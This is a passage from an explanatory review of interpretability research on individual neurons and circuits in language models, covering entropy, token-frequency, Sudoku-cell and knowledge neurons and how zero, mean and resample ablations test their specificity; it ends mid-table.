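An entropy neuron can have a recognisable trigger even though its output affects every token. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of text so that the model could predict the second half by copying the first. Four of the six neurons changed their activation substantially during the repeat. Capping neuron 2378's activation at its first-half average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes the model less confident when it copies, which raises the loss slightly when the copy is right and lowers it a lot when the copy is wrong. In one passage with a misspelling of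 "mesotherapy", the model gave the usual spelling a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron limited the resulting loss.

The signal comes partly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Forcing three of these heads to attend to the first token brought neuron 2378's activation close to its level in the first half of the text. But when the researchers replaced the most important head's output with its average output during repeated text, the activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to the particular tokens. Adding such average outputs on text that was not repeating had little effect, so the neuron may also need a second signal.

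Across 4,000 tokens, ablating entropy neurons in LLaMA-2 7B changed the model's confidence but rarely its most probable token, so measuring only accuracy would have missed almost all of their effect.

The entropy neurons in GPT-2 small also share a few output directions. Directional ablation along one of these would therefore make the model more confident wherever any neuron that writes along it had been active.

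### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group of last-layer neurons that affect the whole vocabulary, called *token-frequency neurons*. Each one moves every logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Neuron F in the table is a simple example. This would be useful when a model cannot predict the next token well, because the best guess is then close to the overall frequency of each token in its training text. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, less confident predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies.

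To find the neurons, they took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives one direction in the space of logits. They mean-ablated each last-layer neuron and measured the change in loss. Then they repeated the measurement after restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction. If l is the vector of logits before ablation, l′ the vector after it and v the frequency direction, the corrected logits are

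l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / (v · v)) v

For five neurons examined in detail, restoring this one component clearly reduced the effect on the loss, so much of what these neurons do is mediated by token frequency.

One of them, neuron 417, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet when it fires more strongly, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies. This happens because the model predicts common tokens too often. If a token makes up 6% of text and the model gives it 10%, lowering its logit brings the prediction closer to its frequency. Projecting the neuron's weights onto the vocabulary gives the correct sign of each logit change, but it can be misleading about whether predictions move toward the token frequencies, because that also depends on what the rest of the model has already predicted.

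### Neurons for single Sudoku cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found neurons that are specific in both trigger and output. They trained an eight-layer transformer on written solutions to Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit once. The vocabulary has a few special tokens and 729 move tokens, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells. The model fills in 98.4% of cells correctly.

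The neurons respond to naked singles, cells for which the rules leave only one possible digit. For each neuron in the last MLP layer and each cell, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the neuron's average activation when the cell had one possible digit with its highest average for any other number of possible digits. The difference was close to zero for nearly all neuron-cell pairs but above 3 for 91 neurons. Of the grid's 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

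Projecting the neurons' output weights through the unembedding shows that each neuron raises the logits of its own cell's nine tokens by 3.00 on average and changes the other 720 by about −0.03. The boost is almost the same for all nine digits, so the neuron is specific to a cell but not to a digit. Earlier layers choose the digit, since the correct one already has the highest logit of the nine in 98.77% of cases before the last MLP layer. Raising all nine together keeps the correct digit ahead and makes the model fill that cell next.

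Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards with two naked singles each and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill.

| Move | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Correct digit in the cell whose neurons they ablated | −11.4 |
| Correct digit in the other naked single | +0.66 |

The odds of the first move relative to the second fell by a factor of about 170,000. The probability of the first move dropped by 0.59.

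The size of the target effect is consistent with the weights. If the projection of 3.00 is the boost per unit of activation, a neuron would have to fire at about 3.8 to add 11.4 to a logit, and the selection rule tends to pick neurons that fire at least that strongly. The rise of 0.66 in the logits of moves in other cells is harder to explain, because at the same activation the weights imply a rise of only about 0.1 when the neuron is removed. Most of the rest probably comes from the normalisation. The ablation removes a large vector from the residual stream, which shrinks the divisor and makes the remaining logits larger. Ablating an entropy neuron makes a model more confident in the same way.

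Measuring both moves in one forward pass is a strong control because they share the same board, position in the text, replacement value and normalisation. If the ablation had simply put the model into an unusual state, both logits should have fallen. Comparing the neuron's effect across two sets of boards could be confounded by differences between them, such as how full the boards were or how confident the model was.

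Unlike many of the language neurons, the ablated neuron is also active during the off-target measurement. It has just added its vector to the residual stream from which the model computes the other move, so ablating it would have damaged that move if many moves depended on its output.

Before the ablation, the model divided its probability roughly evenly between the two moves, so the second could also have fallen substantially. But its *probability* would be a poor control, because probabilities add up to 1. Any probability the first move loses must go to other moves, so the second move's probability would rise even if the neuron had no effect on its logit.

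The control covers only other naked singles, but the model also makes moves for other reasons, such as when a digit fits in only one cell of a row, and it sometimes guesses and backtracks. Judging by the weights, the neurons should hardly affect moves in other cells, whatever the reason, but the ablation did not test this. The setting is also unusually favourable to dedicated neurons, because the last MLP layer has 3,456 neurons for 81 cells, while a language model must handle far more situations than it has neurons.

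Kniazev and Fijalkow used a similar control for three middle-layer attention heads, each of which lowers the logits of illegal moves in one part of the grid. Mean-ablating a head raised the logits of illegal moves in its own part by 0.94 to 1.69 and lowered them in another, comparable part by 0.11 to 0.22.

### Neurons that write what they read

The "an" neuron's input weights also point towards "an", though less closely than its output weights. It fires when the residual stream already points towards "an" and pushes it further in that direction. Gerstner and Schütze measured how common this is in models with gated neurons. They sorted neurons into six classes by comparing each neuron's output vector with its two input vectors, the gate and the linear input, and counted an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5 as a clear relationship.

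| Output compared with linear input | Output also aligned with gate | Output unrelated to gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when its gate detects that a noun should come next. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate detects, but the linear input determines whether it adds or subtracts that direction.

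In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction that they read, or its opposite. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Chance could not produce these shares, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But a cosine of 0.5 is still a loose match, because only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector, and the rest may be related to something else.

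These classes are weak evidence of how widely the model uses a neuron's output. The cosine measures how closely the output aligns with the neuron's own input, but that use depends on which other components write or read the same direction. Two neurons could both have a cosine of 0.7 even if one writes a direction that affects a single rare word and the other writes a direction that hundreds of neurons use.

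Gerstner and Schütze's examples show that neurons of every class can have a fairly specific effect on the logits. They chose one neuron from each of the six classes in OLMo-7B, all from the last few layers and all clearly favouring or suppressing a small set of tokens. The enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the residual stream already contains that prediction. The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the model predicts something like "today" or "nowadays", perhaps because "these days" would also fit. The orthogonal output neuron promotes "there" after phrases such as "here or".

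A close match between a neuron's input and output can be a sign that several components write to the same direction. The "review" neuron fires because the residual stream already points towards "review", so the embedding or some earlier component must have written that signal. Directional ablation along "review" would delete that earlier signal as well as the neuron's own contribution.

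## Neurons credited with storing a fact

The "an" neuron promotes one word, and each Sudoku neuron promotes moves in one cell. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that a handful of other neurons store a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Such neurons would have to promote the right answer over other answers of the same type, and do so only when the text calls for that fact.

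### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older language model that fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The prompts state a fact with the answer left blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They cover 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, called relations, with about nine wordings for each relation.

They scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer. Let P(c) be the probability of the right word when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at c, and let a be its normal activation. The score is a times the average slope of P between 0 and a, which they estimated in 20 steps. The average slope times the distance is the total change, so

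score ≈ P(a) − P(0)

This is the probability the right answer would lose if the experimenter zero-ablated that neuron alone.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that, on most wordings of the fact, scored at least a fifth as high as the best neuron. They adjusted the required share of wordings for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The resulting average of 4.13 is therefore not evidence of how many neurons a fact needs.

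Zeroing the neurons credited with storing a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen for high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The direction of these results is unsurprising, because the score used to select a fact's neurons already estimates the effect of zeroing them.

The neurons' triggers are better evidence that they are related to particular facts. Their average activation was 0.485 on web passages that contained both the subject and the answer, compared with 0.019 on passages that contained only the subject. Pairs of facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons when they came from the same relation and 0.09 when they came from different relations.

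In another test, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the facts of one relation, which is equivalent to zero-ablating those neurons on every input.

| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
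| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage is clearly greater on the erased relation in every row. But a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07% for the right word, so BERT knew very little about birthplaces or occupations before the erasure. The citizenship and workplace results are more informative, with ratios of target to off-target damage of about 9 and 14. The table has no random control, and its last column is an average over all the other relations.

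### The same search finds grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method identified one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun.

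Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of plural words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can accompany a singular noun but more often accompanies a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron's output reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. They make the same argument about facts, proposing that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

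Their second objection is that ablation seldom changes the model's choice. Zeroing the neurons reversed its preference between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite other researchers' tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are stronger evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold the whole fact than against the idea that they hold part of it, because other components may supply enough of the signal to keep the right answer ranked first.

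Their tests of ROME, a method that edits MLP weights rather than activations, give stronger evidence that the edits change wording rather than knowledge. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

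Balogh (*Darkness Visible*, 2026) looked for knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small and found mostly the same ones for unrelated facts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Several of them fire on around 80 to 90% of all tokens, so their triggers are far too broad for a single fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common function words, while attention supplies the facts.

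That increase is hard to reconcile with the score used by Dai and colleagues, in which a high value means zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Balogh's ranking may have ignored the sign of the score, or the neurons may have a very different effect together than alone. The experiment also covers only one layer of a different kind of model, so it doesn't settle what the neurons in BERT do.

### Neurons for a relation

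Some neurons may serve a relation, such as "is the chief executive of", rather than any one fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. For each of 12 relations, they ranked neurons by how well their average output separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then zeroed the top 3,000 and tested the model on 50 facts about subjects not used in the search.

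Accuracy fell for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the new facts had different subjects, the chosen neurons must affect more than the individual facts used to identify them. But accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one of the models. Some relations were also affected much more than others. Zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were zeroed.

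The damage also spread to other relations:

- Zeroing the neurons for a person's father lowered accuracy on mothers. The two sets had 2,053 neurons in common, and the prompts for them had many of the same subjects.
- Zeroing the neurons for which sport a person plays strongly affected answers about playing position, but the reverse was not true.
- Zeroing the constellation neurons lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is in, a much less obvious connection.
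- In the smaller model, accuracy on mothers improved when Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons for any of five other relations.

Average accuracy on the other relations stayed fairly stable until they had zeroed about 3,000 to 10,000 neurons, which they take as support for using 3,000. The average hides the losses and gains listed above because they can cancel out. Because they cite this stability in choosing the number of neurons, it is also weaker evidence that the chosen neurons are specific.

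Zeroing neurons in stages revealed a good deal of redundancy. Across the 12 relations, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 neurons zeroed but incorrectly with 3,000 zeroed. When Liu and colleagues zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model got 25 of those questions wrong. It answered the other 78 correctly with either group zeroed alone, but not with both zeroed.

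Liu and colleagues also count each entry of an MLP layer's total output as a neuron, so some of the units they zeroed are not neurons in the sense used here. These entries make up about one in six of their candidates in the smaller model. Zeroing one removes a small part of the output of every neuron in that layer, much like the faulty head ablation that Huang found. This may explain some of the spread, although the results do not separate the two kinds of unit.

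A neuron that distinguishes a relation is not necessarily the one the model relies on. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), which studies how models retrieve details such as a computer's network address, ranked neurons by ablation and by correlation. The two rankings identified the same neuron as responsible in only one of five models.

### Neurons for a person or place

The best evidence for very narrow neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they looked for the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that activated most strongly and consistently across prompts mentioning that entity. Nearly all of these neurons were in the first six layers. They usually found the same neuron for Barack Obama even when they misspelled his name.

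Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. However, multiplying by −3 changes the residual stream by −4a(x)w, four times as much as zero ablation, and leaves a strong signal in the opposite direction. The loss of recall may therefore be partly due to spoofing. Recall of facts about Trump would be expected to survive if the neuron barely activates on text about him, whatever it writes to the residual stream.

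A second experiment tests the output more directly. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in each question with "X", gave the model an average entity's activations at that position, and then set the chosen neuron to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a right answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they used the neuron for a different entity. So a single neuron can often supply enough of an entity's identity for later layers to retrieve facts about it.

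The researchers chose the best signal strength for each entity, though, and allowed strengths up to 200 times the normal shift away from the average. Results in other model families were weaker and less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B itself, the search assigned one neuron to both "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", so some of these neurons may respond to a word in the name rather than to the entity.

### A signal that is the same for every question

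*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) begins with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at a probability of 91%. Yavuz asked how much one can learn about the chosen neurons from such a result.

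The first study used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and ten questions about capitals, each offering two cities labelled A and B. Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the margin, and changed their activations only at the last token of the prompt.

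Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Neuron 692 in layer 14 was the strongest on all ten questions. Zeroing neurons selected on these questions also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found a small group of neurons that the model uses to answer questions about capitals, although the drop was too small to change its answers.

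Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. The margin hardly changed, and mean ablation gave the same result. If the neurons had carried the information that the capital of France is Paris, activations from a question about Sweden should have changed the margin noticeably.

This is because the activations were nearly the same on every question. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, but on any one question they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. The invented example below compares a neuron like these with one that responds only to France. The last two columns give the change in activation on the question about France.

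| | Activation: France | Activation: Sweden | Activation: Kenya | Change if zeroed | Change if given the Swedish value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron K | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| Neuron L | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Zero ablation can't distinguish K from L, because it removes 2.5 from both. Resampling changes only L substantially. In Yavuz's data, a shift of 0.12 is about 5% of the shift from 2.53 to zero. If the damage is roughly proportional to the shift, mean ablation should lower the margin by about 1% at most, which is consistent with the results.

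The model still depends on this shared signal, which probably helps later layers use an answer that other components supply, perhaps by indicating that the model must now choose between two letters. A constant vector can't favour the right letter by itself, since the right letter is A on some questions and B on others. Neuron 692 also remained the strongest on all ten questions when Yavuz swapped the options.

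The replacement activations all came from questions with the same topic and format, so resampling would not reveal whether the neurons encode that the question is about capitals or that it has two options. Using activations from questions about rivers, or from ordinary prose, would test those possibilities.

### Chains of two facts

The second study used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model first has to identify Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge. For each question, Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer has flipped if the bridge then has a higher logit than the right answer, which is the same as a loss of more than 100% of the margin between them.

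| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped by either of two separate subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical loss of margin on the original question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Typical loss on other two-step questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |
| Typical loss using activations from another two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |

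A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, so the full group was rarely necessary. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a smaller change in the logits is enough to flip an answer with a smaller margin.

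These neurons' activations vary between questions. In the last row, activations from an unrelated two-step question removed most of the margin that had to be overcome to flip the answer. This complicates the claim that the neurons carry "Simba", because those activations had nothing to do with Simba. However, the matching activations raised the bridge's logit by about 4 as well as lowering the right answer's, which disruption alone doesn't easily explain. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

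The effects carried over well to other wordings of the same question, and the ranking of subsets by their effect barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The effects were much weaker on other two-step questions, and Yavuz concludes that the groups are specific to their own chain of facts. In the capital study, by contrast, the effect transferred to every question because the signal was the same for all of them. Good transfer can therefore mean that a group carries a generic signal.

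Weak transfer is also ambiguous. Yavuz tested the Lion King neurons on a question about the Eiffel Tower by replacing their activations with values from the first step of that question. If the neurons have similar activations on both steps, the replacement changes very little, regardless of what their write directions do. The weak effect is thus evidence about when these neurons' activations change, but not necessarily about how widely other computations use their output.

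These results come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, tested on up to 11 two-step questions each. Yavuz drew one random group per question. The claims about necessity apply only within each set of 12 candidates, so the models may contain other neurons that could serve the same function.

### An attention head with two different results

A forum report on Gemma-2-2B describes a similar disagreement between methods about an attention head. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that fires when a word appears for the second time, as on the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." The author then ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences in which a token repeats.

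Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. A researcher using only zero ablation would have concluded that head 3 drives the feature.

The author attributes the difference to the usual problem with zeroing attention heads, which is that their output is never exactly zero in training. The capital study suggests another possible explanation. The average output came from the same kind of sequences, all of which contain a repeat, so mean ablation would preserve at least part of any signal that the head writes in all of them, and the feature might depend on that signal. Taking the average from text without repeats would help decide between the two explanations.

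The report covers one layer of one model and one autoencoder size, and it does not include resample ablation. The author trained two more autoencoders and found a similar feature in each, but warns against relying on the exact percentages. For a different feature, ablating another head reduced activation by about 30% under both methods, so the choice of method doesn't always matter.

### What a claim about a fact requires

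Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on a signal being present. Mean and resample ablation test whether it depends on how the signal varies among the inputs that supply the replacement. If neurons have the same activations on questions about the capitals of France and Sweden, they can't determine which capital the model names, even if zeroing them does a lot of damage. A test of whether neurons store a fact should therefore take replacement activations from prompts that ask for the same relation in the same words but have a different answer.

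Even a large drop under resampling does not establish that the neurons store the fact, because mismatched activations can disrupt the correct answer without encoding a different one. A stricter test is whether the replacement activations produce their own answer, so that activations from the question about Sweden make the model answer "Stockholm" to the question about France. Balogh tried this in GPT-2 small with the 20 top-ranked neurons and five pairs of countries. The model never gave the transplanted answer, and that answer's probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Five pairs and one layer are too few for a general conclusion, but the same experiment on the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT would directly test whether they store facts.

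## Groups of neurons and heads found for one task

While the experiments on facts start from a handful of neurons and test what they store, other researchers start from a whole task, such as adding two numbers, and look for every part of the model that helps with it. The resulting sets can contain thousands of neurons or most of a model's layers. To test whether a set is specific, they ablate it and compare the damage to its own task with the damage to other tasks. The measured specificity depends heavily on whether the set consists of single neurons or whole layers.

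### What a circuit is and how attribution finds one

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a small part of a model's computational graph that underlies the model's behaviour on a task. The graph's nodes are units such as neurons, attention heads or SAE features, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another.

They judge a circuit by its faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when they mean-ablate everything *outside* the circuit. Completeness is the share that remains when they mean-ablate the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness.

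One test was subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures. The replacement values appear to be averages over sentences of the same kind, which would preserve any signal shared by all these sentences. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but probably not everything the model needs to produce a verb. Neither measure shows whether the same neurons also matter for addition.

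Ablating every unit separately would take one run of the model per unit, so researchers estimate the effects instead. They use pairs of prompts, x and x′, that differ in one detail and have different right answers. The basic estimate for a neuron is

score = (a(x) − a(x′)) × g

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. Li and Subramani use two refinements of this formula. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages g over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) calculates g as if the model's non-linear steps were linear.

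The invented example below compares this score with the estimated effect of zeroing the neuron, which is a(x) × g.

| | a(x) | a(x′) | g | Attribution score | Estimated effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron S | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Neuron T | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron U | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model depends most on neuron S, but S gets a score of zero because its activation is the same on both prompts. The neurons that Yavuz found for questions about capitals behaved much like S. This kind of attribution tends to miss neurons whose activation is the same on every prompt, and those are the neurons most likely to matter for other tasks too. Circuits made of neurons may therefore look more specific than the computation they describe.

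### Testing each circuit on every task

Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, naming who received an object, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, answering easy science exam questions, and answering hard ones.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest scores. The units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks in the first run, and single MLP neurons in the second. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of that task's lists. They zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

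Their specificity gap for a task is the drop in accuracy from ablating that task's circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from ablating each of the other five circuits. The gap defined earlier instead compares the effects of one ablation on several tasks. The two gaps can differ for a single task, but their averages over all six tasks are equal if the earlier gap also uses the average off-target effect. Both averages then equal the average drop over the six matched pairs of circuit and task, minus the average drop over the 30 mismatched pairs.

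| Units | Attribution method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Median reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

The gaps are in percentage points. With heads and blocks chosen by EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were 13.1 and 13.7. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. For neurons, the gap was at least 17.5 points in every model.

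Zeroing the neuron circuits also harmed other tasks, despite the gap of 29 points. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. Zeroing another task's neurons removed 26 to 31% of the accuracy on these same tasks. Zeroing the matching circuit therefore did only about two to four times as much damage as zeroing a mismatched one.

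Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. For addition it is about 4%, so most of the neurons that matter for one addition problem are not among those that recur across addition problems. This is still more than chance would produce, because almost no neuron would appear in half of the lists if each were a random tenth of the neurons. But the gaps of 27 and 29 points describe only the recurring neurons, and don't show whether the other 96% of each list is specific to the task.

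The recurring units may not be the ones that select the answer. Ablating the neurons found for the task of naming a recipient did not change accuracy on that task. Zeroing the 256 recurring SAE features in Gemma-2-2B also left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the features listed for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the wording of the prompt template, and that those that select the name vary by prompt. On the other tasks, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had roughly a tenth as many units.

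The gaps correspond to how much the circuits overlap. Measured as the fraction of units in either circuit that are in both, the overlap between two tasks' EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks averaged 0.56. For neuron circuits it was at most 0.19, except between the easy and hard science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. The circuits also depended on the attribution method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23, less than the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

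Mean ablation gave slightly larger gaps than zero ablation, so the contrast between neurons and larger units isn't an artefact of setting activations to zero. However, the researchers computed the averages on altered prompts from the same task they were testing. A neuron that fires only on addition prompts therefore stays inactive on science questions under both methods. The large gaps for neurons are good evidence of differences in when the neurons are active and how their activations vary, but not of specific write directions.

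### Why whole MLP blocks look unspecific

The size of the ablation is part of the explanation. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of these is 24 units. Under EAP-IG, the average list for an addition prompt contained 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, every list for addition contained all 28 MLP blocks. A model is unlikely to perform any task without any of its MLP blocks. If ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's circuit both destroy performance on the task, the gap between the two results must be close to zero.

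The RelP results fit this explanation. RelP's addition circuit for Gemma-2-2B contains about 11 of the 26 blocks, and that model's average gap is 13.1 points. Its addition circuit for Llama-3.2-3B contains about 25 of the 28 blocks, and that model's average gap is 0.1 points.

Li and Subramani also tested smaller sets, keeping only the heads and blocks that appeared in all 1,000 lists for a task. They then divided each pair of circuits into units that both tasks used and units that only one used. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the units exclusive to one task usually damaged the other tasks at least as much as that one. For addition, however, ablating the exclusive units removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the others. Addition was therefore the only one of the six tasks with a fairly specific set of heads and blocks. They did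 not repeat the test with neurons because the neuron circuits had almost no overlap.

A block also has a much broader trigger than the neurons inside it. A block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons and writes

a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂(x)w₈₁₉₂

Suppose each of a block's 8,192 neurons fires independently on 1% of tokens. About 82 neurons then fire on a typical token, and the probability that all of them are silent is 0.99⁸¹⁹², or less than one in 10³⁵. Zeroing one neuron changes nothing on 99% of tokens, but zeroing the block changes the residual stream on every token. If 80 of its neurons help with addition and a different 80 help with colours, the block will appear in the circuits for both tasks, and ablating it will damage both.

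Some of the overlap may also be genuine. Seventeen units (14 MLP blocks and three heads) appear in all six EAP-IG circuits for Llama-3.2-3B. One of the heads attends mainly to the start of the text. Another puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition prompts and 47% on the names in prompts about recipients, so it seems to pick out the important tokens whatever the task.

The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that two tasks often need different neurons in the same block. However, attribution would miss neurons like S that support both tasks with a constant signal, which weakens this evidence.

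### Neurons for a domain of tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a much larger contrast between tasks. The study covers 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), which correspond to different networks in the human brain. It uses six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

The researchers scored every MLP neuron with the basic attribution formula at the last token of the prompt and summed the scores over all examples of a task. They kept the top 0.1%, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They tested these neurons on each of the other tasks by counterfactual ablation. For example, to test the addition neurons on a grammar prompt, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a version of that prompt altered to have a different correct answer.

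| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop, other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| All tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 | 10.3 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The pattern held in each of the six models, with overall ratios from 6.1 to 12.3.

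Both studies found that ablating neurons did more damage to the matching tasks, though the size of the effect differed for several reasons. The newer study's tenfold ratio isn't comparable to the older study's gap of 0.7 points, which is for heads and blocks, because the newer study didn't test those.

One difference is the number of neurons. The circuits that Li and Subramani ablated in Gemma-2-2B averaged 2,242 neurons, about 0.9% of the model's total and nine times the share in the newer study. The next table shows the newer study's results for different shares in Qwen2.5-32B. The gaps are calculated from the two drops.

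| Share of neurons ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
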